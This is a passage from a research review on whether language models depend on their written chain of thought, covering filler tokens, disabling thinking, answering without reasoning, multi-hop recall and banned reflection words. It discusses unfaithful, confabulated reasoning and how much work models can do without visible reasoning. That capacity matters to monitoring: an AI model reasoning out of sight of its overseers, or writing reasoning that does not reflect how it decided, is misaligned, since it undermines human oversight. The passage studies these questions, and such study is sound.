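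Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight sets, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of a 175-billion-parameter one. When they gave models between two and sixteen numbers to add, larger models were more likely to give the same answer with and without reasoning, and so were models given easier sums. These results are better evidence that larger models depend less on their written reasoning than that they reason less faithfully, which is how Lanham and colleagues describe them. They concede that reasoning written after a model has settled on an answer could still be faithful.

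Researchers still use all four tests. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) compares languages with more and less available text, then repeats the analysis after adjusting for the length of the reasoning and the model's confidence in its answer.

### Five requirements from the human experiments

The faults of the suppression experiments suggest five requirements for tests on models:

1. Check that the block worked.
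2. Match the control.
3. Compare tasks that should need words with tasks that shouldn't.
4. Allow for other routes to the answer.
5. Don't read a null result as absence.

People told to keep saying "ba" sometimes slow down or stop when the main task gets hard, and models don't always follow instructions either. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, told DeepSeek-R1 to solve AIME problems within budgets of 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. It wrote about 8,000 tokens whatever the budget. Going by the increases they report, its reasoning was only about a quarter longer with the largest budget than with the smallest. *Thinking Inertia* (2026), which covers six models from several developers, also reports that models keep thinking when told not to. Because an instruction to limit or skip reasoning may not work, experimenters need to measure what the model wrote.

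The choice of control can change the result considerably. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models either their own reasoning or other text of the same length, then made them answer multiple-choice questions. The table shows how much each kind of text changed accuracy compared with no reasoning, across the models and two question sets.

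| Text before the answer | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own reasoning with its tokens shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Reasoning about another question can mislead a model, so an experimenter who used only that control would exaggerate the benefit of the right reasoning. An experimenter who used only shuffled reasoning would understate it, because shuffled reasoning still contains useful words and perhaps the answer itself. Ballon and colleagues used several controls, which gives a range of estimates instead of a single figure that depends on the choice of control.

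A control can also show that what looks like an effect of doing a second task comes only from the extra text. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, mixed sums into sentences, as in "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =", and then asked about the sentence. In one condition the models had to solve the sums, and in the control condition they had to ignore them. Four of the seven models generally did worse with the sums present, but solving them made no significant further difference.

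To compare tasks properly, the experimenter needs some idea of what writing can contribute to each one. In Dai and Fan (2026), *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, models counted identical items, such as a long row of the letter "a" separated by commas. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning switched on and off, leaving out any in which the switch had not verifiably worked. Reasoning used 224 times as many tokens in the median pair, but the median change in how far the models could count was zero. On an object-tracking task, reasoning increased the length that models could handle several times over.

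Both tasks have many steps, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. Dai and Fan suggest that written reasoning helps when a model can find the place in the input that each note refers to. For example, the note "after the third swap, the ball is in position 4" shows where to continue, but "37 so far" doesn't, because the 37th "a" looks like all the others.

Differences in difficulty make tasks hard to compare, as they do in the human experiments. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of Lanham and colleagues' results, reports that interventions changed many answers on logical reasoning tasks but few on tests of "crystallized knowledge". We would expect this if recall doesn't need words. But the model also answered 96% of ARC Easy questions correctly without written reasoning, and when it finds questions that easy, the text can change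 few of its answers.

A model may reach the answer in a way that its text doesn't mention. Barez and colleagues describe hard competition problems on which models wrote nonsensical leaps but still gave the correct solution. They suggest memorised patterns as one possible shortcut, and think that finding such shortcuts requires access to the model's internal activations. Changing the numbers in a familiar problem makes a memorised answer less useful. An experimenter can also supply the intermediate results in the prompt. If filler then does little harm, the model probably needed its text mainly to store those results.

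A null result can occur because the block failed, the model had a second route to the answer, or the test had too few questions. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common scoring rule for the filler test that counts reasoning as unfaithful if replacing it with filler leaves the answer unchanged. This rule treats a null result as proof of unfaithfulness, even though the model may have had a second route.

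*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) shows how hard it is to avoid this mistake. Hu and Wang ran two open-weight reasoning models at low, medium and high effort to test whether the setting changed how closely reasoning length matched the time people took. They rightly warn that finding no change would be uninformative if the setting hadn't altered reasoning length, and on arithmetic it hardly altered it. Their Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect, were between 0.41 and 0.43, and by their own standard only values below a third count as moderate evidence for no effect. Even so, they conclude that the match is "robust" to changes in effort, which these results can't establish.

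Small positive results need similar care. In single runs, two models seemed to count 36% and 28% less far when Dai and Fan gave them a second task, applying a rule to a row of digits. Over five runs each, neither model's limit was lower with this task than with the controls. One of the models did count a third less far when it had to follow a chain of pointers, and that effect appeared in all five runs. Dai and Fan note that this doesn't show that counting and following pointers share a resource, since the tasks could interfere in other ways.

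### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter gives a model two sets of questions. The serial task is to follow a ball through a long series of swaps, and the recall task is to name the capitals of countries. The figures in this table are invented.

| Condition | Serial task: % correct | Recall task: % correct |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 92 | 88 |
| With filler of the same length | 40 | 86 |
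| With nothing before the answer | 38 | 87 |

With *A* for accuracy, the total benefit of reasoning splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{nothing}} = (A_{\text{reasoning}} - A_{\text{filler}}) + (A_{\text{filler}} - A_{\text{nothing}}).$$

The first bracket, the content effect, is 52 points on the serial task and 2 on the recall task. The second, the effect of the extra tokens, is 2 points on the serial task and −1 on the recall task. So the model gains a lot from what it writes when it has to follow the ball, and almost nothing from the extra tokens alone.

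The content effect on the serial task is too large to be due to chance, but the small effects are much less certain. If we treat the conditions as independent samples, with 200 questions per task, the 95% interval for the 2-point token effect runs from about −8 to 12 points, so the experiment rules out a large token effect but not a modest one. Detecting a true 2-point effect with 80% probability would take about 9,300 questions in each condition, though using the same questions in every condition could reduce that number.

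The two tasks also differ in how much room they leave for improvement. The model got 87% of the recall questions right with nothing before the answer, so reasoning could have added at most 13 points. A fairer comparison would use obscure capitals, chosen so that the model started at about 38% on both tasks. If the content effect on those capitals were still close to 2, the experimenter could argue much more confidently that the model needs the text for the serial task but not for recall.

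Filler might also lower the model's score, which would make the content effect look too large. That seems unlikely here, because the model did about as well with filler as with neither filler nor reasoning. But if the model had scored 20% with filler on the serial task, the content effect would have been 72 points, even though the reasoning was no better. The experimenter would then need another control to measure how much of the difference came from the strangeness of the filler.

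Suppose the experimenter next puts the ball's position after every tenth swap in the prompt, and accuracy with filler rises from 40% to 85%. Evidently the model could track the ball through short runs of swaps without writing, but had needed the text to carry the position from one run to the next. Showing a plus sign has a similar effect on people who alternate between addition and subtraction.

### Objections to the comparison

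A model's written reasoning is also its input, so replacing the reasoning with filler removes whatever the model had stored there. This may be more like taking away someone's notes halfway through a long multiplication than making them say "ba". They would probably do worse without the notes, but that wouldn't show that they think in words. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), compares chain of thought to thinking out loud, in which a person's spoken steps feed back into their reasoning. Thinking out loud seems a closer comparison than inner speech, though spoken words fade and a model's tokens remain in its input.

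For the same reason, psychologists' second tasks don't transfer easily to models. *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (2026) includes an instruction to silently remember the words "TIGER, RED, JULY" and give them at the end. The words stay in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to rehearse them. Another instruction is to multiply 34 by 26 without showing any working. The model could leave that computation until it writes the result, so the multiplication might never compete with the main task.

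Another objection is that edited text may be unlike anything the model saw in training. Lanham and colleagues suggest this is one reason long rows of ellipses lowered accuracy on two of their sets. Saying "ba" to a metronome is also odd, but people are used to talking while doing other things. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* addresses the problem with a single "...", because earlier work had found filler without repetition more reliable. However, three dots don't match the length of the reasoning, so this version can't separate the effect of the content from that of the extra tokens. Training the model on filler beforehand would make long filler more familiar, but it would also change the model.

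People also keep thinking while they repeat a word, and each step of that thinking can use the result of the one before. A model can't do this while writing a row of dots, so filler restricts a model more than suppression restricts a person, at least on tasks with many steps. A 52-point fall under filler therefore can't be compared directly with a slight slowing under suppression.

An experimenter can change 1410 to 1510 in a model's text, but nobody can make such a change in a person's inner speech. Some of the experiments on models, including those that insert mistakes, therefore have no human result to compare with. The closest human experiment might be to alter someone's written notes while they weren't looking, which would again test their use of notes rather than their inner speech.

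### Writers who draw or resist the parallel

Some researchers compare written reasoning with deliberate thought in general. In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022), the experimenters write that it serves as a System 2 process, which is what psychologists call slow, effortful thinking. They gave ChatGPT models trick questions that invite a quick wrong answer. Reasoning helped the models avoid the traps, but they still solved a great majority of the questions when told to give the shortest possible answer. The models therefore didn't need to write out any reasoning for most of those questions.

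The philosopher Cameron Buckner draws the parallel differently in *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, suggesting that a language model could coordinate a larger artificial system's separate parts for perception, memory and imagination, as inner speech does for a person. The whole model would then correspond to inner speech, and the equivalent of suppression would be to switch the model off and see what the rest of the system could do. Buckner's case for the importance of inner speech in adults relies partly on the reorientation experiment by Hermer-Vazquez and colleagues, which has not replicated well.

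Barez and colleagues warn against treating models as human, but compare unfaithful reasoning with human confabulation. People often give plausible but wrong reasons for their choices. In patients who have had surgery to separate the brain's hemispheres, the hemisphere that controls language makes up explanations for actions the other one started. These explanations come after the action, as Claude's description of carrying the 1 came after its answer, whereas written reasoning comes before the answer.

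Comșa and Shanahan reject Gemini's account of how it revised a poem, but add that such an account might make sense from a model that reasons in writing first. The text would then contain the drafts and changes, so the account of the revisions would be accurate. It still wouldn't show that the model experienced anything, or that the text recorded every influence on the poem.

### People and models on the same problems

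Several researchers have given people and models the same problems, usually to compare the time people take with the number of tokens the models write. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote more on problems that took people longer, with an average correlation of 0.57 within each type of task. Hu and Wang found correlations from 0.24 to 0.91 in the two models they tested. Their problems included 168 arithmetic items that 60 people had solved.

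Part of such a correlation may come from the length of the questions. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), people choosing between possible explanations took longer over longer items (correlation 0.67). After an adjustment for length, the relation between people's times and the number of tokens was still highly significant for one model, GPT-OSS-120B. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 items made of invented words, found no general correspondence between the two measures.

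Even a perfect correlation between the length of a model's text and people's thinking time wouldn't show that the text produces the model's answers. A hard problem could increase both even if nothing the model wrote affected its answer. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares people and models on content moderation dilemmas, also acknowledges that these correlations don't establish a connection between the methods people and models use.

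Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote, on average, over 1,000 tokens more about sentences containing a kind of faulty comparison that people find hard to process than about similar sentences without the fault. This resembles people's difficulty, but the model also often wrote about 1,000 tokens on the ordinary sentences, and sometimes around 3,000, repeating the same points. That is a reason to doubt the resemblance, because people understand such sentences without any discussion of grammar.

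Emura and Sugawara's experiment comes closest to giving people and models the same interference test, because they also gave some of their cluttered sentences to people. They recruited 33 people and kept 14 after applying the same screening as for the models. These 14 understood plausible sentences better than implausible ones such as "The cocktail blended the bartender". The gap was 2.5 percentage points with no sums, 3.5 when people ignored the sums and 6.4 when they solved them. GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, showed a similar tendency. The human sample was too small for statistical tests, and the sums gave people and models extra work without specifically blocking their use of words.

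None of these studies used the same problems to test both people with their inner speech blocked and models with their written reasoning blocked. The suppression experiments therefore support conclusions about models only by analogy between similar designs, and direct evidence has to come from experiments on models.

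## Experiments that stop a model from writing its reasoning

The most direct way to test whether a model needs its written reasoning is to make it answer without any and measure how much worse it does. Many developers provide a setting that turns thinking off, and an experimenter can also tell the model to give only the answer. But often neither method stops the model from reasoning in writing.

### Models that go on reasoning with thinking switched off

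*Thinking Inertia* measures how often this happens. The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash under these conditions:

- thinking on;
- thinking off, or at the minimum where the developer allows no "off";
- thinking off, with an instruction to think step by step;
- thinking off, with permission for a short lead-in but no explanation;
- thinking off, with an instruction to answer directly without any reasoning;
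- thinking off, with "The answer is" supplied as the start of the model's reply (Qwen3 and DeepSeek only).

They measured visible reasoning in three ways. They counted the replies that contained only the answer. They used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers, to score how closely any text besides the answer was related to the question. They also used GPT-5.5 to judge whether that text contained a step of inference. Restating the question or writing a phrase like "Let me think about this" did not count. Five people labelled 402 of the texts and agreed with GPT-5.5 an average of 98.8% of the time on whether a text contained inference.

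With its thinking switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned visibly in 99.9% of its answers to open-ended questions. The setting removes the separate thinking section, but the model writes its steps in the ordinary reply instead. The next table gives averages by question type. The inference columns cover all the models, and the accuracy columns cover the four for which the researchers could write the start of the reply.

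| Type of question | Visible inference: thinking off | Visible inference: also told not to reason | Accuracy: thinking off | Accuracy: reply begins "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2% | 0.1% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 45.6% | 5.4% | 77.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended (mathematics) | 99.7% | 62.0% | 83.8% | 32.8% |

An experimenter who only used the switch on the mathematics problems would be comparing two kinds of written reasoning. If accuracy hardly changed, they might wrongly conclude that the model didn't need to write anything. Experiments on people have the same weakness when nobody records how well the participants keep saying "ba".

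A partial block also makes the effect look smaller. In the five models whose thinking can be fully disabled, the instruction to answer directly raised the share of answer-only replies to open-ended questions from near zero to about 40%, and accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the 40% of replies that gave only an answer, accuracy on those questions fell by about 38 points. This estimate is rough, because the other replies may have contained shorter reasoning than before, and answer-only replies may have been more common on easy problems.

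Starting the model's reply with "The answer is" blocks written reasoning more strongly, and accuracy on open-ended questions fell by 51 points. The researchers scored the first answer the model gave, which makes sense because nothing written afterwards could have affected it. But the models sometimes left the answer box empty or unclosed, or reasoned inside it, so trouble with the format may explain some of the drop.

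The type of question also affects how well the block works. The yes-or-no questions were mostly about facts and the open-ended ones were all mathematics, so the table can't show whether format or subject made the difference. To test this, the researchers took the multiple-choice questions that had numerical answers, rewrote them in the other two formats, and gave all three versions to Qwen3-32B with thinking off. The model gave an answer with no reasoning for 62.5% of the yes-or-no versions, 10.5% of the multiple-choice versions and none of the open-ended ones.

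Its accuracy was 78.9%, 77.8% and 52.6%, respectively. Guessing raises the first figure more than the second, because it is right about half the time on a yes-or-no question (if half of the proposed answers are correct) and at most a quarter of the time with four options. Allowing for guesses, the model could answer roughly 58% of the yes-or-no versions and at least 70% of the multiple-choice ones.

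Whether a model leaves out its reasoning also depends on the subject. On multiple-choice questions with thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer on 95.5% of humanities questions but on 36.4% of those in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. An experimenter who discarded every reply containing reasoning would therefore be left with mostly humanities questions, on which written reasoning may matter least.

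Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, used another kind of partial block. They filled the thinking section with a sentence saying that the thinking was finished, and the model went straight to its solution. Limited to about 700 tokens, it solved 51.3% of one set of competition problems this way, against 28.9% when it thought first. This shows that a model with few tokens may do better if it skips a long exploratory stage. It doesn't show how the model would do without writing any steps, because the solution could still contain all of them.

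### Mathematics answered at once

In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) blocked written reasoning more strictly. He gave each model ten examples of problems answered immediately and told it to reply with just the number. For Anthropic's models, he also started the reply with "Answer:" so that the model would write the answer next.

Without written reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 80–90% of old AIME problems and of problems from the large collection that MATH-500 comes from. It did about as well on the hard ones as on the easy ones, which suggests it had memorised many of the answers. Greenblatt therefore assembled 907 other problems from American middle-school contests, Hungarian high-school contests and one recent university-run contest. On these, the model's success rate fell steadily as the problems got harder. He can't rule out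 some memorisation, since most of the problems were probably in the training data.

Opus 4.5 solved 45% of these problems when it had to answer at once, and 91% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. By this measure, it needed written reasoning for about half of the problems it could solve. One problem it could solve at once, at least after reading it five times, was to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles together in pairs. The first tentacle has 7 possible partners, the next free one has 5, and the next has 3, which makes 7 × 5 × 3 = 105.

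To compare models over time, Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated each model's *time horizon*, which is how long a person would take on problems the model has an even chance of solving. Without written reasoning, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the time horizon of the best models had been doubling every nine months. Opus 4.5 also estimated the human times, based on a typical student who had qualified for AIME. If it tends to overestimate the time for problems that models find hard, the relationship between human time and the models' success will look neater than it is.

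At that rate, the horizon would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, from that month, instead puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at roughly 15 to 40 minutes across many kinds of task. It also cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone. The evaluators had earlier predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

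The block seems to have worked on Astra. The evaluators told it to produce the answer as the very first token, and OpenAI's interface reported no hidden reasoning tokens. The estimate of Astra's time horizon is much less certain. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the 37 sets of tasks, so it failed too rarely to show where its limit lies. The evaluators added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. On the short-answer tasks, this reduced the estimate from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. It is reasonable to assume that Astra can't do four days of work before its first token, but the estimate depends largely on how many imaginary tasks the evaluators added and how long they made them.

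The scores on individual tasks are more informative. All of those below are for answers given at once.

| Task | Correct |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% |
| Grade-school word problems | 97% |
| Graduate-level science, multiple choice (GPQA Diamond) | 89% |
| Chess puzzles | 78% |
| Competition mathematics | 77% |
| Tower of London | 70% |
| Abstract visual patterns (ARC-AGI-2) | 55% |
| Sudoku | 31% |
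| Crosswords | 24% |
| KenKen (a number grid with arithmetic rules) | 15% |

A single time horizon leaves out most of this variation. Astra had an even chance of solving competition problems that take people 15 to 25 minutes, but for KenKen it did that well only on grids that take people about half a minute or less. Perhaps this is because each number in a grid limits the others, and a solver often has to try one and go back, which people usually do with a pencil. The time a person needs for a task is therefore a poor guide to whether a model needs to write out its reasoning.

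In 2024, Zayne Sprague and colleagues combined results from more than 100 papers and ran their own tests on 14 models. They found that written reasoning helped mainly with mathematics and logic. On MMLU, models did almost as well without it unless the question or the reply contained an equals sign. Models are still likely to need written reasoning for the same kinds of task, but the difficulty at which they need it has changed. Written reasoning could add at most three points to Astra's score on grade-school problems, which were a standard demonstration of its value in 2022. It could still add as many as 85 points on KenKen.

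Astra's design complicates the comparison with older models. *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese translation of an essay by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, cites a report by The Information that Astra sends its activations through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token. This would let it do more steps in a row without writing. Raschka doubts that this explains why Astra writes less when it does reason. He thinks stronger models make fewer mistakes and so need to write out less of their working. OpenAI's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's gives him some support. If the statement is right, most of the improvement since GPT-4 must come from something other than depth, such as better use of each layer or more memorised results.

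### Chains of facts

Written reasoning should matter when a model has to recall one fact before it can look up the next. But a model can sometimes get the second fact without the first. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, uses the example of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" without finding the year, because the actress and the country often appear together in its training data. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together there.

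Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models, including GPT-4o, on fictional facts and then asked questions that combined two of them. The models could answer when they wrote out their reasoning. When they didn't, they succeeded if the two facts had appeared together in training or were in the prompt, but failed completely if they had learned each fact from a separate document. Because the facts were fictional, the models could not have learned the answers in earlier training, but they may also have learned these facts less thoroughly than facts that appear thousands of times in training data.

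Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) again uses real facts, combined in ways that are unlikely to occur in any text. One question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. Always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time. The scores are for answers given immediately, and the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include the benefit of filler text.

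| Model | Two facts in a row | Three facts in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four facts in a row, every model was at or near chance. The Gemini figures are less certain than the others because Google doesn't let users turn the model's reasoning off. Greenblatt instead wrote the start of the model's reply himself and counted any reply that came with reasoning as wrong, which may understate what the model can do. He also sees a small chance that the figures overstate it, if the service he used to reach the model sometimes failed to return reasoning that had taken place.

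A smaller comparison separates recalling facts from using them in sequence. A model asked for the atomic number of uranium plus Euler's age at death can recall 92 and 76 at the same time and add them. Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of such questions right. When Greenblatt asked for the name of the element whose atomic number was the sum of two facts, its score fell to 7.3%. Opus 4.5 presumably knows the elements by number, so it seems to have trouble using a sum it has just computed. If it could write the sum down, the last step would be an ordinary question about one fact. Gemini 3 Pro also did much worse on the questions with the extra step (36.0% against 89.0%), but it could evidently answer some of them without writing anything.

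Having to recall the facts is also an obstacle, in addition to the number of steps. Greenblatt also put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 could look up each step instead of recalling it. When the questions and tables were repeated, it got all the two-step and three-step chains right, and more than three quarters of the four-step chains. This may be because the model retrieves remembered facts in particular layers. Unless it writes the first fact down, the computation may already have passed the layers it would need to retrieve the second.

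Astra followed chains of up to ten look-ups without an error, but tasks that supply the links in the prompt don't test whether a model can recall ten facts in a row.

### Filler and repeated questions

A model that answers immediately loses both the content of its reasoning and the extra tokens it would have produced before answering, and filler text restores only the tokens.

In 2024, Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman showed that filler dots can help a model trained to use them. They trained small transformers on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, the models solved problems that they couldn't solve without the dots. Filler suits this task because a model can check many sets of three numbers at the same time. But the models learned to use the dots only with detailed training examples that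 showed how to divide up the work. Ordinary language models get no such training, and the assistant that Lanham and colleagues tested in 2023 gained nothing from filler.

More recent models do gain from filler. Greenblatt put filler after the problem, usually the numbers from 1 to 100 or 1 to 300, and told the model that this was to give it extra space to process the problem. In another condition, he repeated the problem several times instead. The table shows the results on 600 arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations each, which the models answered without written reasoning.

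| Model | Problem once | With filler to 100 | Problem ten times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 16.2% | 15.0% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.0% | 14.2% | 14.3% |

The gains of 12 to 14 points for Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are far too large to be due to chance, since Greenblatt compared the same problems with and without the extra text. The last three models show no clear effect, which agrees with the results of Ballon and colleagues, whose open-weight models gained little or nothing from random tokens. Results from open-weight models alone don't show that filler is useless to language models in general. Claude 3 Opus, released in early 2024, was the first model to show a measurable gain, so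 the effect existed for well over a year before Greenblatt reported it.

Gemini 3 Pro's score fell 21 points with filler, which seems odd because repetition raised it. The fall may have come from failures to block the model's reasoning. Greenblatt noticed that some amounts of filler and repetition made Gemini models return reasoning much more often, and he counted those replies as wrong.

The kind of filler hardly matters. On the competition problems, Opus 4.5 went from 45% to 51% with counting, 50% with dots and 51% with meaningless Latin, so the numbers in the counting filler weren't what helped with the arithmetic. In theory, filler should help with calculations that a model can do in parallel, and a long arithmetic expression contains some of these. Greenblatt's competition problems also involve a lot of arithmetic, and he notes that his results are compatible with filler helping only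 with arithmetic.

Repetition may help for a different reason. When a model first reads a problem, it processes the early words before it reaches the question. When it reads the second copy, it can use the whole problem to process every word. Rereading a question helps people in a similar way, and people wouldn't usually call that thinking in words.

Filler gives Opus 4.5 only a small part of the benefit of written reasoning. On the competition problems, reasoning raised its accuracy from 45.2% to 90.6%, a gain of 45.4 points, while counting to 300 raised it by 5.8 points. When the model counted to 3,000, its accuracy was only 50.2%. The extra tokens alone account for about 13% of the benefit, and the other 87% depends on the content of the reasoning.

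The proportion is very different for Astra. The evaluators gave it 897 competition problems, apparently Greenblatt's set without the ten he used as examples. Astra got 77.1% right when it answered immediately, and counting to 500 first added 12.4 points. Even if written reasoning raised its score to 100%, filler would have provided more than half of the gain. With filler alone, Astra came within about a point of what Opus 4.5 scored with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. A newer model is more likely to have seen the problems and their answers during training, but memorisation by itself wouldn't explain why counting helps.

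Filler did less for Astra on other tasks. It raised Astra's score by up to 4.5 points when the task was to compute hashes, which are short codes derived from a text by fixed rules, and by at most 3.7 points on the science questions. On a set of 106 numerical questions about strategic scheming, counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points. On several other sets, Astra already scored at or near 100%, so filler could hardly raise its score. The evaluators didn't include repeated questions or any other kind of filler in these runs. Their instructions also mentioned the filler, so part of any change could come from the instructions.

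### Longer and shorter reasoning with the same plan

Another way to separate length from content is to compare a short and a long solution that a model wrote to the same problem using the same approach. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, collected many solutions to each problem from 25 models. They paired short solutions with ones at least 50% longer, and kept only the pairs that another model judged to follow the same plan. Nobody edited the text, so the comparison avoids the objection that rewritten reasoning is unlike anything the model would write.

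On MATH-500, the longer solutions of most reasoning models were no more accurate than the shorter ones (a difference of −0.5 percentage points). Five models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model were 1.9 points more accurate with longer solutions. For models without reasoning training, the difference was 0.4 points, though on the easier GSM8K problems two of them were about 5 and 8 points more accurate with longer solutions.

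Without the check on plans, longer solutions looked worse, because models write more when they are struggling. Matching the plans reduces this problem but may not eliminate it. A model may choose the same plan twice, make a mistake the second time, and write more to find it. Extra text could therefore help on average but appear to make no difference.

Wang and Reid also examined what the extra text in the longer solutions contained. Restating or elaborating a step was no more common when the longer solution beat the shorter one it was paired with than when it lost. For the DeepSeek models, and to some extent for other reasoning models, checking a result, such as by putting it back into the original equation, was more common in the longer solutions that won. This is a correlation, but one we would expect if content matters more than length.

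The result depends partly on which judge decides whether two plans are the same. When Claude Opus 4.8 replaced the original judge, the DeepSeek models' advantage from longer solutions rose to 3.2 points, and the other reasoning models' stayed near zero. The difference for models without reasoning training changed from +0.4 to −2.4 points, so Wang and Reid's description of the pattern as independent of the judge doesn't hold for those models.

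In a second set of experiments, Wang and Reid had models rewrite solutions in a concise and a verbose form, with the same calculations in both. They then hid the numbers and asked a model to complete the answer. Verbose versions usually helped by 1 to 4 points, and this advantage roughly tripled under a more thorough method that hid every number. Wang and Reid take this as evidence that the prose carries useful structure. But hiding the numbers damages the concise version more. "47 × 30 = 1410" becomes blanks around a multiplication sign and an equals sign, while "multiply the price of one ticket by the number of visitors" loses nothing. The larger gap shows that prose can stand in for missing numbers, but not that it helps when the numbers are there.

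Wang and Reid's filler control fits the question better. They padded concise solutions with fluent but irrelevant text and compared these with genuine longer solutions of about the same length. All six models answered more accurately with the genuine longer solutions, by 2 to 25 points. Compared with the concise solution alone, padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. Filler clearly recovers much less of the benefit than real content does, but Wang and Reid's conclusion that it recovers none is a little too strong, given the 4.9-point gain in one model.

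These results don't conflict with Greenblatt's. His models had no written steps, so only the filler allowed them extra computation. Wang and Reid added padding to solutions that already contained the steps, where extra computation may have helped little. Their six models may also have been unable to use filler.

### Forbidding "wait" and "hmm"

Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" before they check a result or change course. These words look like signs of thinking, and an experimenter can forbid them without stopping the rest of the reasoning. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, forbade them in two small models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In one condition, they asked the model to avoid a list of such words and write formally. In another, whenever the model was about to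 complete a listed word, they set that word's probability to zero so the model could not write it.

The second method blocks words unusually reliably, and Yu and colleagues also used good controls. In one control they forbade randomly chosen words, and in another they forbade words that the models used as often as the target words. The table shows how often the larger model, with 7 billion parameters, was right on its first attempt. BIG-Bench Hard is a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

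| Words made impossible | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| "Wait", "hmm" and similar | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |
| Random words | 61.5% | 39.0% | 20.1% | 88.8% |
| Equally common words | 64.9% | 39.4% | 20.5% | 88.4% |

The model did slightly better without the reflection words on three sets and slightly worse on GSM8K. On every set, it scored lower without other words than without these. The smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, depended more on the reflection words in mathematics. Its AIME score fell from 15.1% to 10.1% when it couldn't write them, and to 6.7% when the instructions told it not to. The AIME set has only 30 problems, so 6.7% is two problems. All the AIME scores in the instruction condition correspond to whole numbers of problems, which looks more like a single run than the average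 of five that Yu and colleagues describe.

They limited every solution to 4,096 tokens, which may explain some of the improvement. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 8,000 tokens on AIME problems in the experiments by Marjanović and colleagues, so models trained to imitate it probably often ran out of space. If forbidding "wait" made solutions shorter, more of them would have reached an answer before the limit. Forbidding it might then have no benefit, or do harm, with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

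The list of forbidden words is also broader than its description. It includes "I", "we", "let", "using" and "case", which appear in ordinary mathematical writing. Banning them changes the style of the whole solution as well as its expressions of doubt.

Yu and colleagues found that the models could still check and correct their work without any of the listed words. For example, a model that can't write "wait" can still write "substituting this value gives 14, not 15" and revise its answer. To find out whether models need to check their work, an experimenter would have to remove the checks themselves and leave the rest of the solution unchanged.

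## Experiments that cut the reasoning short, or read the answer inside the model

An experimenter can also let a model write out its full reasoning and then look for the point at which it had the answer. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 by truncating the reasoning. Another method uses a probe to look for the answer in the model's activations, without interrupting the model.

### Stopping after each sentence

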